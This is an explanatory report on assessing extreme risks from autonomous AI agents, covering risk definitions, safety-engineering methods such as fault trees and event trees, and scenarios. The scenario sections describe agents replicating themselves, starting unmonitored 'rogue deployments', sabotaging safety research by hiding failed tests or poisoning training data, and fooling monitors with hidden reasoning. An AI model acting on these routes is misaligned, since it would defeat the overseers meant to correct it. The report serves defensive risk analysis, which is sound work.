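# Modelling and testing for extreme risks from autonomous AI agents

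## Agents, extreme risk and the terms of risk assessment

An autonomous AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) running in a loop with tools that let it read and edit files, run programs, browse the web, send messages and, if someone gives it an account, spend money. Companies already use agents to write software and to carry out parts of AI research. Assessments of extreme risk consider whether one agent, or many together, could cause a catastrophe or help a person to cause one. The field is young and takes much of its vocabulary and method from older fields such as nuclear safety, where engineers also had to assess the risk of accidents that had never happened.

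### One task, followed through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small job through Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The scaffold, which is the software around the model (Bolin calls it the "harness"), then assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.

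The model's reply is either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. In the README job it is a request to run a command that prints the file. The model cannot run anything itself. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back, and the model produces its next reply with the README's contents in view. The prompt grows with every round. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the text approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version and carries on. The loop ends when a reply holds no tool call, only a message that the diagram is there. (Bolin's imaginary user answers that it lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again.)

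Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as the system that keeps calling a model inside an environment. By that definition, the same model with different tools is a different agent. This matters for safety because limits on one tool may not apply to another. The Codex sandbox, for example, limits file and network access only for the built-in command tool; tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Finding out what an agent can reach therefore requires reading its configuration as well as testing its model.

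An agent's tool calls take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that the closing message signals that work has stopped. A payment or an email is harder to undo than a diagram. Because nobody has to approve each step, an early error can carry into later ones. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery from basic errors in long workflows among the things that leading systems still do badly. One step can also give the agent more access for the next, as when it opens a file that contains the password to another machine.

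### Extreme risk, and the difference between can and would

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the historical starting point for this work. It defines a risk as extreme if the harm would be extremely large even relative to the scale on which people use the system, and it gives two measures of that harm. The first is the size of the damage: tens of thousands of lives, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental loss. The second is disruption of the social and political order, with examples that range from war between states to the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. This second measure is loose enough to include "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". For agents, the core cases are mass casualties and a lasting loss of human control.

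Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's dangerous capabilities, which are things it can do that would be useful for causing extreme harm, from its propensity, which is its tendency to put those capabilities to harmful use. A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do when it tries, and a propensity evaluation (they say "alignment evaluation") tests what it chooses to do when it has the opportunity. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. The one most directly relevant to agents is self-proliferation, also called autonomous replication, which involves breaking out of the local environment, earning money, buying cloud computing with it and operating many other AI systems.

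Capability and good behaviour require different evidence. One successful run is enough to show that an agent can do something, but a failed run is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps raised its performance significantly. Good behaviour is harder still to establish, because it has to hold in situations that no tester has tried. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

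Propensity also need not come from the model. A criminal who uses an agent supplies the intent, and the user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply skills the model lacks. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or its goals were wrong. The rule is cautious, and it lets a developer act before anyone has solved the harder problem of measuring propensity. They leave out harm from incompetence because, they argue, existing tests cover it. That exclusion made more sense for the chatbots of 2023 than it does for agents, whose mistakes can take effect before a person sees them.

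### Risk as a set of triplets

Neither property amounts to a risk by itself. The definition that most of the field has inherited comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who worked in the shadow of a disputed government study of nuclear reactors. A risk analysis, they argue, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the complete set of them:

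R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, n

They object to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death have the same product, but nobody would plan for them in the same way. They instead sort the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging. If the scenarios do not overlap, the sum Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ is the probability of damage at least as bad as xᵢ, the damage in scenario i. The sums form a falling curve when plotted against damage, and they define risk as the whole curve. Extreme risks are at its far right end, and an average can easily hide them.

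A critic of the reactor study had complained that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover infinite possibilities, so the danger lies in what the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a category called "other" to the list, with its own probability. They note that we always have some evidence about this category, because nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is more reassuring for a technology with a long operating history than for one whose latest version is a few weeks old. Shevlane and colleagues add that a highly capable AI model could find routes to its goals that no analyst anticipated, which is a reason to keep the probability of "other" large for AI.

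International standards define risk in different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and may be good or bad, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The paper gives priority to Guide 51. For extreme risks this seems right, because a developer's objectives include revenue and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not its shareholders.

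### Hazard, harm, threat: one example

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its servers, and copies of the agent start running on rented computers without authorisation. The terms of risk assessment refer to different parts of this scenario.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of danger | An agent able to set up copies of itself, with credentials that reach outside networks |
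| Harm | The damage that results | Patients die after hospitals lose their computer systems |
| Scenario | A causal chain of steps from a hazard to a harm | The agent finds a key, copies its files to an outside server, earns money, rents more machines, and the copies extort hospitals |
| Threat model | A scenario in which an actor, human or AI, pursues the harmful steps on purpose | A criminal directs the spread, or the agent itself spreads in order to avoid being shut down |
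| Risk model | A set of scenarios with an estimate of likelihood and severity for each | Theft, escape and accident, each with a probability and a range of losses |

Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean to explain the first distinction. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a large risk in a rowboat but a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*. The difference is due to safeguards, which can reduce a risk but never eliminate it. For the server agent, the safeguards might be a spending limit on the cloud account, an alarm on large outgoing file transfers and an identity check by the firm that rents out the computers.

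The unauthorised copying is an intermediate step between hazard and harm. A thousand idle copies would do little more than add to someone's cloud computing costs. An assessor who stops at "the agent replicates" has described an alarming event but not how it would hurt people. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published AI scenarios usually fail to cover the whole path from hazard to harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm.

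The same copies could also appear without any bad intent. Suppose the agent is instructed to keep a service running and starts a replacement copy whenever a health check fails. A faulty check could then produce thousands of copies. This is a scenario but not a threat model, a term that Touzet and colleagues reserve for cases with an adversary who intends harm, though they acknowledge that some sources also include accidents. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a spending limit that stops a runaway program may not stop an adversary who looks for a second account.

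The example also shows where test results fit in a risk model. If an agent succeeds in nine out of ten attempts to copy itself in a laboratory, the result provides a figure for one link in one chain. Touzet and colleagues criticise public risk estimates because most stop at measuring capabilities, which are inputs to a risk model, whereas decision-makers need its outputs, expressed in units of likelihood and harm.

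### Why agents are hard to assess

Insurers can count house fires, but nobody has a series of agent-caused catastrophes to count. Real incidents, such as the one involving the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, provide evidence about the early steps of some scenarios but not the last ones. Kaplan and Garrick faced the same difficulty with reactors and responded by distinguishing frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief and can be used even where no trials exist. To give probability a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 expresses the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon will carry the number 632 or lower.

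A risk estimate depends on what the assessor knows. A man who doesn't know that pranksters have put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, as happened in Los Angeles, will think reaching in is much less risky than someone who saw them do it will. Developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders don't, so careful assessments of the same agent by a developer and an outsider can differ for that reason alone.

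A second difficulty is that assessors cannot derive an AI model's behaviour from its design, as they can when they use a reactor's drawings to work out what happens if a given valve sticks. Touzet and colleagues describe AI models as "grown": an optimisation procedure fits billions or trillions of numbers to data, and the developers end up with no blueprint of the internal logic. Assessors therefore have to observe what a model does, and its behaviour in a laboratory does not establish how it will behave elsewhere. This gap between testing and real use may be widening. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

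The pace of progress also makes agents hard to assess. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined the evaluation organisation METR, published predictions of what agents would be able to do in software engineering by the end of the year. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged them much too conservative. METR later spent eleven weeks examining the developer Anthropic from the inside. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's explanation of the speed-up, so readers have to take that explanation largely on trust. Even at the low end of the range, a developer may replace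 a system before an assessment that takes a few months is finished. A change of tools can also make an assessment out of date, even if the model stays the same.

Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

### Agents in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete, on their own, 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four working hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's test results that month were also uneven. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reported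 steady gains on tasks where a computer can check the result, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models had designed to be useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data of this kind prove that benchmarks overstate what agents do in real work.

### The order of an assessment

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Planning comes before any test, because it fixes the criteria for judging the results. These include risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must act. The assessment of an agent then proceeds in roughly this order, and assessors return to earlier steps as results come in:

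1. Write down scenarios that lead from the agent to a catastrophe.
2. Analyse them, using safety engineering for failures and accidents and security methods for deliberate action.
3. Attach a probability and a severity to each scenario.
4. Test what the agent can do and what it would do, and estimate from a limited number of tests how often rare failures occur.
5. Forecast when agents will cross the thresholds that they have not yet reached.
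6. Compare the scenarios and estimates with real incidents.
7. Reach a verdict, and give outsiders enough of the evidence to review it.

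## Writing down how an agent could cause a catastrophe

To write a scenario, an assessor first chooses the harm, then asks what would have to happen just before it, and repeats the question until the chain reaches an agent that exists or soon could. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios often stop before anyone gets hurt, and starting from the harm guards against this.

### Working back from the harm

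Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes one such exercise in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues chose human extinction as the harm and looked for ways an AI could cause it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They judged that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but that mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could.

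The team also identified four things, all of which the AI would have to do to succeed: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without people to support it.

This list depends heavily on which harm is chosen. A nuclear war would far exceed the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues count as extreme, but it is excluded when the harm is extinction. An AI whose plan left survivors would not need to meet the fourth requirement, because people could still run the power stations.

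For each step, the assessor then states what must be true for the agent to take it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) names three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The same conditions can be applied to a single step. To rent more computers, for example, the agent must be able to open an account and pay, it must try to do so, and its deployment must give it money and a network connection. A customer service chatbot without access to cloud computing cannot take this step, however capable its model is.

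Propensity is often the vaguest condition in a scenario. Unless a criminal supplies the intent, the writer has to explain why the agent would act against its operator. Training is one possible cause. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

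The argument usually used to get from an example like the misplaced coin to an agent that plans against its developer is called instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as follows. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more money and computers, and worse if people switch it off or correct it. An agent that pursues its goal persistently enough therefore has a reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who tries to stop it. The argument doesn't specify how persistent the agent must be, so anyone writing a scenario that relies on it should state the agent's goal and explain how resisting people would serve it.

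### Autonomous replication

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (METR, 2023) gives an early list of steps. Under its definition, a system is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it can make money, use the money to obtain computing power, and install and improve its own weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) and scaffolding on new machines. In 2024, METR published its rogue replication threat model, which concerns agents that spread outside human control. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar threat models under other names. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the three organisations' threat models and finds that they share the same main elements of acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement.

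With a beginning and an end added, the chain has five steps.

| Step | What must be true | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | A leak, a theft, an open release or the agent itself puts the files on an outside machine | Limits on outgoing data |
| Acquire money and computing power | The agent can earn, steal or hijack what it needs | Identity checks, frozen accounts, a shortage of suitable machines |
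| Run copies | Copies can set themselves up on unfamiliar systems and recover from errors | Mistakes that build up over long tasks |
| Resist shutdown | New copies start faster than defenders remove old ones | Cloud companies and police who cooperate |
| Grow large enough to matter | The population can do damage on an extreme scale | Any of the obstacles above, as defenders learn |

METR deliberately left the first step out of its 2023 definition because somebody may leak or steal the weights, and bad actors could then train the model further to bring out its full ability. An agent can therefore meet the definition without being able to break out of its developer's systems. The difficulty of the first step depends on who moves the weights. A person who deliberately launches a replicating agent already has the weights, a machine and a reason to do it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack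 and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes this case from that of an agent that replicates on its own initiative, and notes that the second faces additional barriers.

The second step looks like the main bottleneck, at least for an agent that rents computers. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud account. An agent that hijacks other people's machines needs no account, however, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that even actors with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. Hijacking is limited because a large model needs specialised chips and a lot of memory, which most computers on the internet lack. A smaller number of copies on well-equipped machines could still use ordinary computers for attack or concealment.

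Whether copies of an agent could keep themselves running depends partly on how long a task agents can complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the requirement at tasks that take a person weeks, and contrasts this with GPT-5, which completed software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. If "weeks" means two working weeks, the gap is about five doublings. It would close in roughly twenty months at the rate cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which is one doubling every four months. This estimate is crude. It may be too short, because succeeding half the time is poor for a process that has to run without pause, or too long, because a large population can survive losing many of its copies.

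People disagree most about the fourth step. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a growing population, spread over many places, with no single off switch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues from evolution that copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently will outcompete the rest, making the population harder to remove. This effect seems real but easy to overstate, because copies of one set of weights differ only in their instructions, stored notes and further training, and selection can't act until such differences appear and persist. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find catastrophic outcomes implausible because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, and that these experts see a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence.

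Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made an unusually definite claim about the last step. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), he wrote in September that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could within 6 to 12 months take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. That would meet Shevlane and colleagues' economic measure of extreme harm. To turn the warning into a scenario, an assessor would still have to explain how the swarm gets past defenders who can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities. The test evidence is also unsettled, as Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of replication that met their criteria, and the results conflicted.

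### A rogue deployment inside an AI developer

An agent can escape oversight without leaving its developer's data centre. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent. This includes cases where a thief runs a stolen model or an employee skips the safety steps out of laziness. METR defines the term more narrowly as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

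Suppose a developer has agents write and run code on machines that hold the model's own weights. A monitoring program reads everything the agents do. The scenario then runs like this:

1. An agent writes a short program that starts another copy of the model outside the monitored system.
2. The hidden copy uses its small allowance of computing power to look for a larger and more lasting one.
3. It carries out the long work that a catastrophe requires, such as gathering resources or building a weapon, while nobody watches.
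4. The developer finds out too late to prevent the harm.

Shlegeris is concerned about rogue deployments because starting one may be much easier than causing a catastrophe. An agent without wildly superhuman abilities would need many actions to cause a catastrophe, and the monitor could catch it at any of them. Starting a rogue deployment may take only about twenty lines of simple code, after which the agent can act unmonitored. He argues that even one hour on ten specialised chips could allow thousands of unmonitored actions in search of something more permanent.

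The bottleneck is therefore making the deployment last. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly concluded that the agents then inside four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones.

Shlegeris acknowledges that the difficulty of the first step depends on how the developer sets up its systems. If agents can do their research through an interface that never exposes the weights, they cannot simply load the model into a program of their own. He still worries more about internal rogue deployments than about stolen weights, because a cap on outgoing data might be enough to stop anyone from copying such large files out unnoticed. However, the developer knows where the data centre is and can stop an internal deployment by shutting the whole centre down. This safeguard works only if somebody notices the deployment in time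 and is willing to accept the disruption.

### Sabotage by an agent trusted with high-stakes work

An agent can also do harm through the work its developer assigned, even with every safety measure switched on. Evan Hubinger, in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, argues that this deserves attention for agents of roughly human ability, well above the models of the time but below superintelligence. Such agents are useful enough for people to trust them with important work.

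In AI research, the chain might begin when a developer asks agents to check whether the next model is safe. One of them, pursuing a goal the developer does not share, hides a failed test or plants flawed examples in the training data. Reviewers accept the work, so the developer concludes that the new model is trustworthy and gives it wider access. The new model then causes the harm. An honest mistake that nobody catches could produce the same false confidence, so assessors can also write an accidental version of this chain. Shlegeris also imagines a case outside AI research, in which an agent puts carefully chosen errors into intelligence analyses until the analysts recommend a foolish war.

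The hard part of causing a catastrophe without a rogue deployment is going unnoticed for long enough. Shlegeris suspects that such catastrophes usually take many actions, all of them open to inspection. He thinks the agent could still avoid detection by finding an input that makes the monitoring model approve everything, reasoning in a code hidden inside ordinary text, or spreading a bias so thinly that no single answer looks wrong. Each of these methods takes more skill than starting an unmonitored copy.

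The main doubt about this reasoning is how many actions a catastrophe would take. Shlegeris himself mentions that a few might be enough if an agent corrupts its successor's training data and the successor carries out the remaining steps. He calls this the most compelling example he has heard of a small act with very large consequences. How far it applies depends on how much a developer relies on any single result and whether other people or models repeat the important experiments.

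Others doubt that today's agents hold hidden aims. Uuk and colleagues examined eight properties and found the broadest evidence for strategic deception, but they rated it only "weakly plausible", partly because models may have matched patterns in artificial prompts without pursuing any goal. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

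### Active and passive loss of control

Researchers use the term active loss of control for cases where AI systems work against human control, as in the scenarios above. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts this with passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Active loss of control is intentional if somebody designs or instructs the system to undermine control, and unintentional otherwise. When the report appeared, researchers had given the most attention to unintentional active loss of control.

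In a simple example of passive loss of control, a bank lets agents approve small loans, then large ones, then set the rules for lending. Each change saves money, and the staff who used to do the work leave. Some years later the bank cannot go back to making these decisions itself, although no agent has broken a rule. If most banks, ministries and armies do the same, people may lose influence over the direction of society without any open conflict. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that the literature calls this "gradual disempowerment". They also describe a mixed case, "accumulative" loss of control, in which vulnerabilities build up slowly until some trigger causes the system to fail.

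Uuk and colleagues leave the passive kind out of their study and concentrate on AI systems that seek power, because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Gradual loss of influence is also hard to fit into this type of scenario. The chain of events has no adversary and no single step at which a safeguard fails, and a developer cannot use a short test of a model to find out how a ministry will have changed in ten years. The usual remedy of delaying a company's model would not work either, because it does little about a habit that many organisations share.

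These reasons concern method and do not show that passive loss of control is less likely. Studies of people already provide some evidence for its early steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. They also cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both effects are far less severe than a society losing control, but they suggest that the passive and active kinds are connected, because a reviewer who has stopped reading an agent's work closely is also less likely to catch sabotage.

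*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, finds no common definition of "loss of control" clear enough to act on. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, the *Playbook* distinguishes three degrees: deviation, where the harm is limited and easy to interrupt; bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it; and strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and hard to interrupt. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as the critical one, because planners can prepare a response only if control can be regained.

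The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the phrase more broadly. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that such events are already happening and citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as his example. That attack was a serious out-of-scope action, but it lasted about two and a half days, so it does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition.

### Do the scenarios cover what is likely?

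Critics can object, with some justification, that such lists reflect what researchers can imagine or measure. Vermeer's team began with three threats already commonly regarded as existential. Uuk and colleagues took their eight properties from existing threat models and then looked for studies of them, so a danger missing from the threat models could not appear in their results. They selected the 19 studies partly for their influence on the debate, which they admit favours striking positive findings. There also seems to be more evidence on properties that are easier to test. They could make seven assessments of studies on deception, which researchers can stage in a conversation, but only two on replication.

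Some of these gaps are unavoidable. No responsible researcher will release a replicating agent onto the internet to test how far it spreads. Uuk and colleagues conclude that realistic evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties, and that risks with complicated causes will tend to look less well supported than risks with simple ones, even when the danger is similar. This is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as a sign of safety, but it does not help anyone decide which of two untestable scenarios is more likely.

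An assessor can cover some scenarios without imagining them. Shlegeris, for example, divides catastrophes caused by a developer's model into those that involve a rogue deployment, meaning one without safety measures, and those that do not, so every such catastrophe falls into one of the two groups. A measure that prevents rogue deployments also works against plans nobody has thought of, if they need such a deployment. Likewise, removing one of Vermeer's four requirements blocks every route that depends on it. But the examples within a group can still miss scenarios. All of Shlegeris's examples involve a human or AI attacker, so they leave out the bank that drifts into dependence, although it would formally belong to the group without a rogue deployment.

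The Hugging Face attack involved steps familiar from the replication scenarios. According to IBTimes UK, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, used exposed credentials and ran code on dozens of another company's servers. OpenAI described their actions as a by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity test, a more mundane motive than seeking power. This is only one incident, but it suggests that scenario writers may be better at predicting what agents do than why they do it, and that a safeguard should not depend on guessing the motive correctly.

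Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Scenarios that an assessor has left out belong in Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other". If an assessment covers only replication, rogue deployment and sabotage, the gradual loss of human influence belongs in that category, with its own probability.

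## Fault trees, event trees and other methods from safety engineering

Safety engineers use diagrams and tables to work out which combinations of events in a scenario lead to harm and which safeguards could prevent it. In the earlier example of a company that uses an agent to maintain its servers, a copy of the agent starts running on an outside computer without authorisation. More copies follow, and they eventually shut down hospital computer systems. Each of the main methods shows something different about this scenario.

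### Working backwards and forwards

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the "top event", and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Let the top event T be that an unauthorised copy runs on an outside computer, and suppose that it requires the following:

- The agent can read its own model files (A).
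- The alarm on large outgoing transfers fails to sound (B), or it sounds and nobody responds in time (C).
- The agent passes the identity check for a new cloud account (D), or it finds a key to an existing one (E).

In logical notation, T = A AND (B OR C) AND (D OR E). Engineers then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that can produce the top event. This tree has four: ABD, ABE, ACD and ACE. Because A appears in all four, keeping the agent away from the model files would block every route in the tree, while a stricter identity check would block only two. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets in this way to decide which causes to quantify and fix first. The analysis misses any route that the analyst left out of the tree, such as an employee carrying the files out of the building.

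An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and splits at each step according to whether the next thing goes wrong. Here the initiating event can be the same unauthorised copy. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Probability | Outcome if the chain stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody shuts the copy down in its first days | 0.1 | A brief incident |
| 2. It obtains the means to run more copies | 0.3 | One copy survives for a while |
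| 3. Copies spread faster than defenders remove them | 0.05 | Defenders clear the outbreak |
| 4. The copies disable hospitals on an extreme scale | 0.1 | A lasting and costly nuisance |

If the steps are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700. This is the chance for each copy that gets out, so the analyst still has to estimate how often copies get out. The other four paths end in lesser harms, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.07, 0.0285 and 0.00135. Once the analyst adds the damage for each path, the five paths are five of the triplets that make up a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's definition.

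### When one mistake affects every step

The figure of 0.00015 assumes that the steps are independent, which is probably wrong for an agent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is far more capable than its testers believe, and that every step then has a probability of 0.5. To keep each step's overall probability unchanged, the analyst has to use a lower probability for the other 90% of cases. For the first step, this lower probability q satisfies 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × q = 0.1, so q is about 0.056.

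| Step | Overall | If far more capable (10%) | Otherwise (90%) | Given that the earlier steps happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 |

If the model is far more capable, the probability that all four steps happen is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Multiplying by the 10% chance of this case gives 0.00625, or 1 in 160. The other 90% of cases add nothing because the third step never happens in them. The result is about 42 times higher than before, but checking each step separately would not reveal the increase because the overall probability of each step is unchanged.

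The last column shows the source of the difference. A copy surviving its first days is evidence that the model is the far more capable kind, and raises the chance of that from 10% to 50%. By the third step, the correct figure is 0.32, not 0.05. An event tree gives the correct answer only if each branch's probability is conditional on everything that happened before it.

The table contains a zero because the chance of hidden capability already accounts for the whole 0.05 at step three, which leaves no chance of an ordinary model outrunning its defenders. An analyst who thinks an ordinary model might sometimes do so has to raise the estimate for that step. The joint probability stays well above the independent figure even if the chance of hidden capability is lower than 10%. It is about 21 times as high with a 5% chance and about five times as high with a 1% chance.

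In a common-cause failure, a single event makes several parts of a system fail. The usual example is a flood that disables both a pump and its backup. Underestimating an AI agent's capabilities can similarly weaken many safeguards at once. Touzet and colleagues therefore want risk models to represent such dependencies explicitly, for example with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities.

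### Failure modes and barriers

In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts go through a system one component at a time and work out how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For the transfer alarm, one failure mode is that its warnings go to an inbox nobody reads. The cause might be that an employee left, and the effect is that files leave unnoticed. The remedy is to send the warnings to whoever is on call.

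An extended version ranks the failures. Analysts commonly score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. An alarm failure with scores of 9, 3 and 8 gets a priority number of 216. A rare catastrophe and a frequent annoyance can get the same number, which is the weakness Kaplan and Garrick saw in "probability times consequence".

Touzet and colleagues try the method on a model's training. Their component is the mechanism that trains the model on human ratings, and the failure mode is that the model learns to deceive its raters. They score this failure as catastrophic, unlikely and extremely hard to detect. The entry is a useful reminder to look for deception, but the analyst has no record of past failures from which to estimate the likelihood, as they would for a valve.

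A bow-tie diagram puts a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right, joined at one critical event. Analysts mark the barriers on both sides. For the server agent, the barriers on the left are restricted file access, the transfer alarm and the identity check. Those on the right include hospitals that can work without their main computers and a cloud company that closes the accounts. The diagram makes it obvious if a company has invested only in prevention and has no plan for a copy that gets out. It can also help analysts notice that two barriers share a weakness. For example, if the same small team answers the alarm and carries out the shutdown, both barriers may fail on a holiday weekend.

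### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, also covers accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. It treats safety as a matter of control. People, teams and programs give commands to the processes below them and receive feedback, and accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits. The analysis has four stages:

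1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. (A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, which is narrower than "a source of danger".)
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback they get.
3. For every command, ask whether it could be unsafe if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
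4. Work out why each of these unsafe commands might occur.

One command in the server example is the order to shut the agent down. The security team may never give it, or may give it because of a false alarm while the agent is restoring a critical service. They may also give it after the copy has left, or let the agent run again before anyone has found the copy. Each of these failures leads to a different safety requirement, and a company that had only asked whether the off switch works would have missed most of them.

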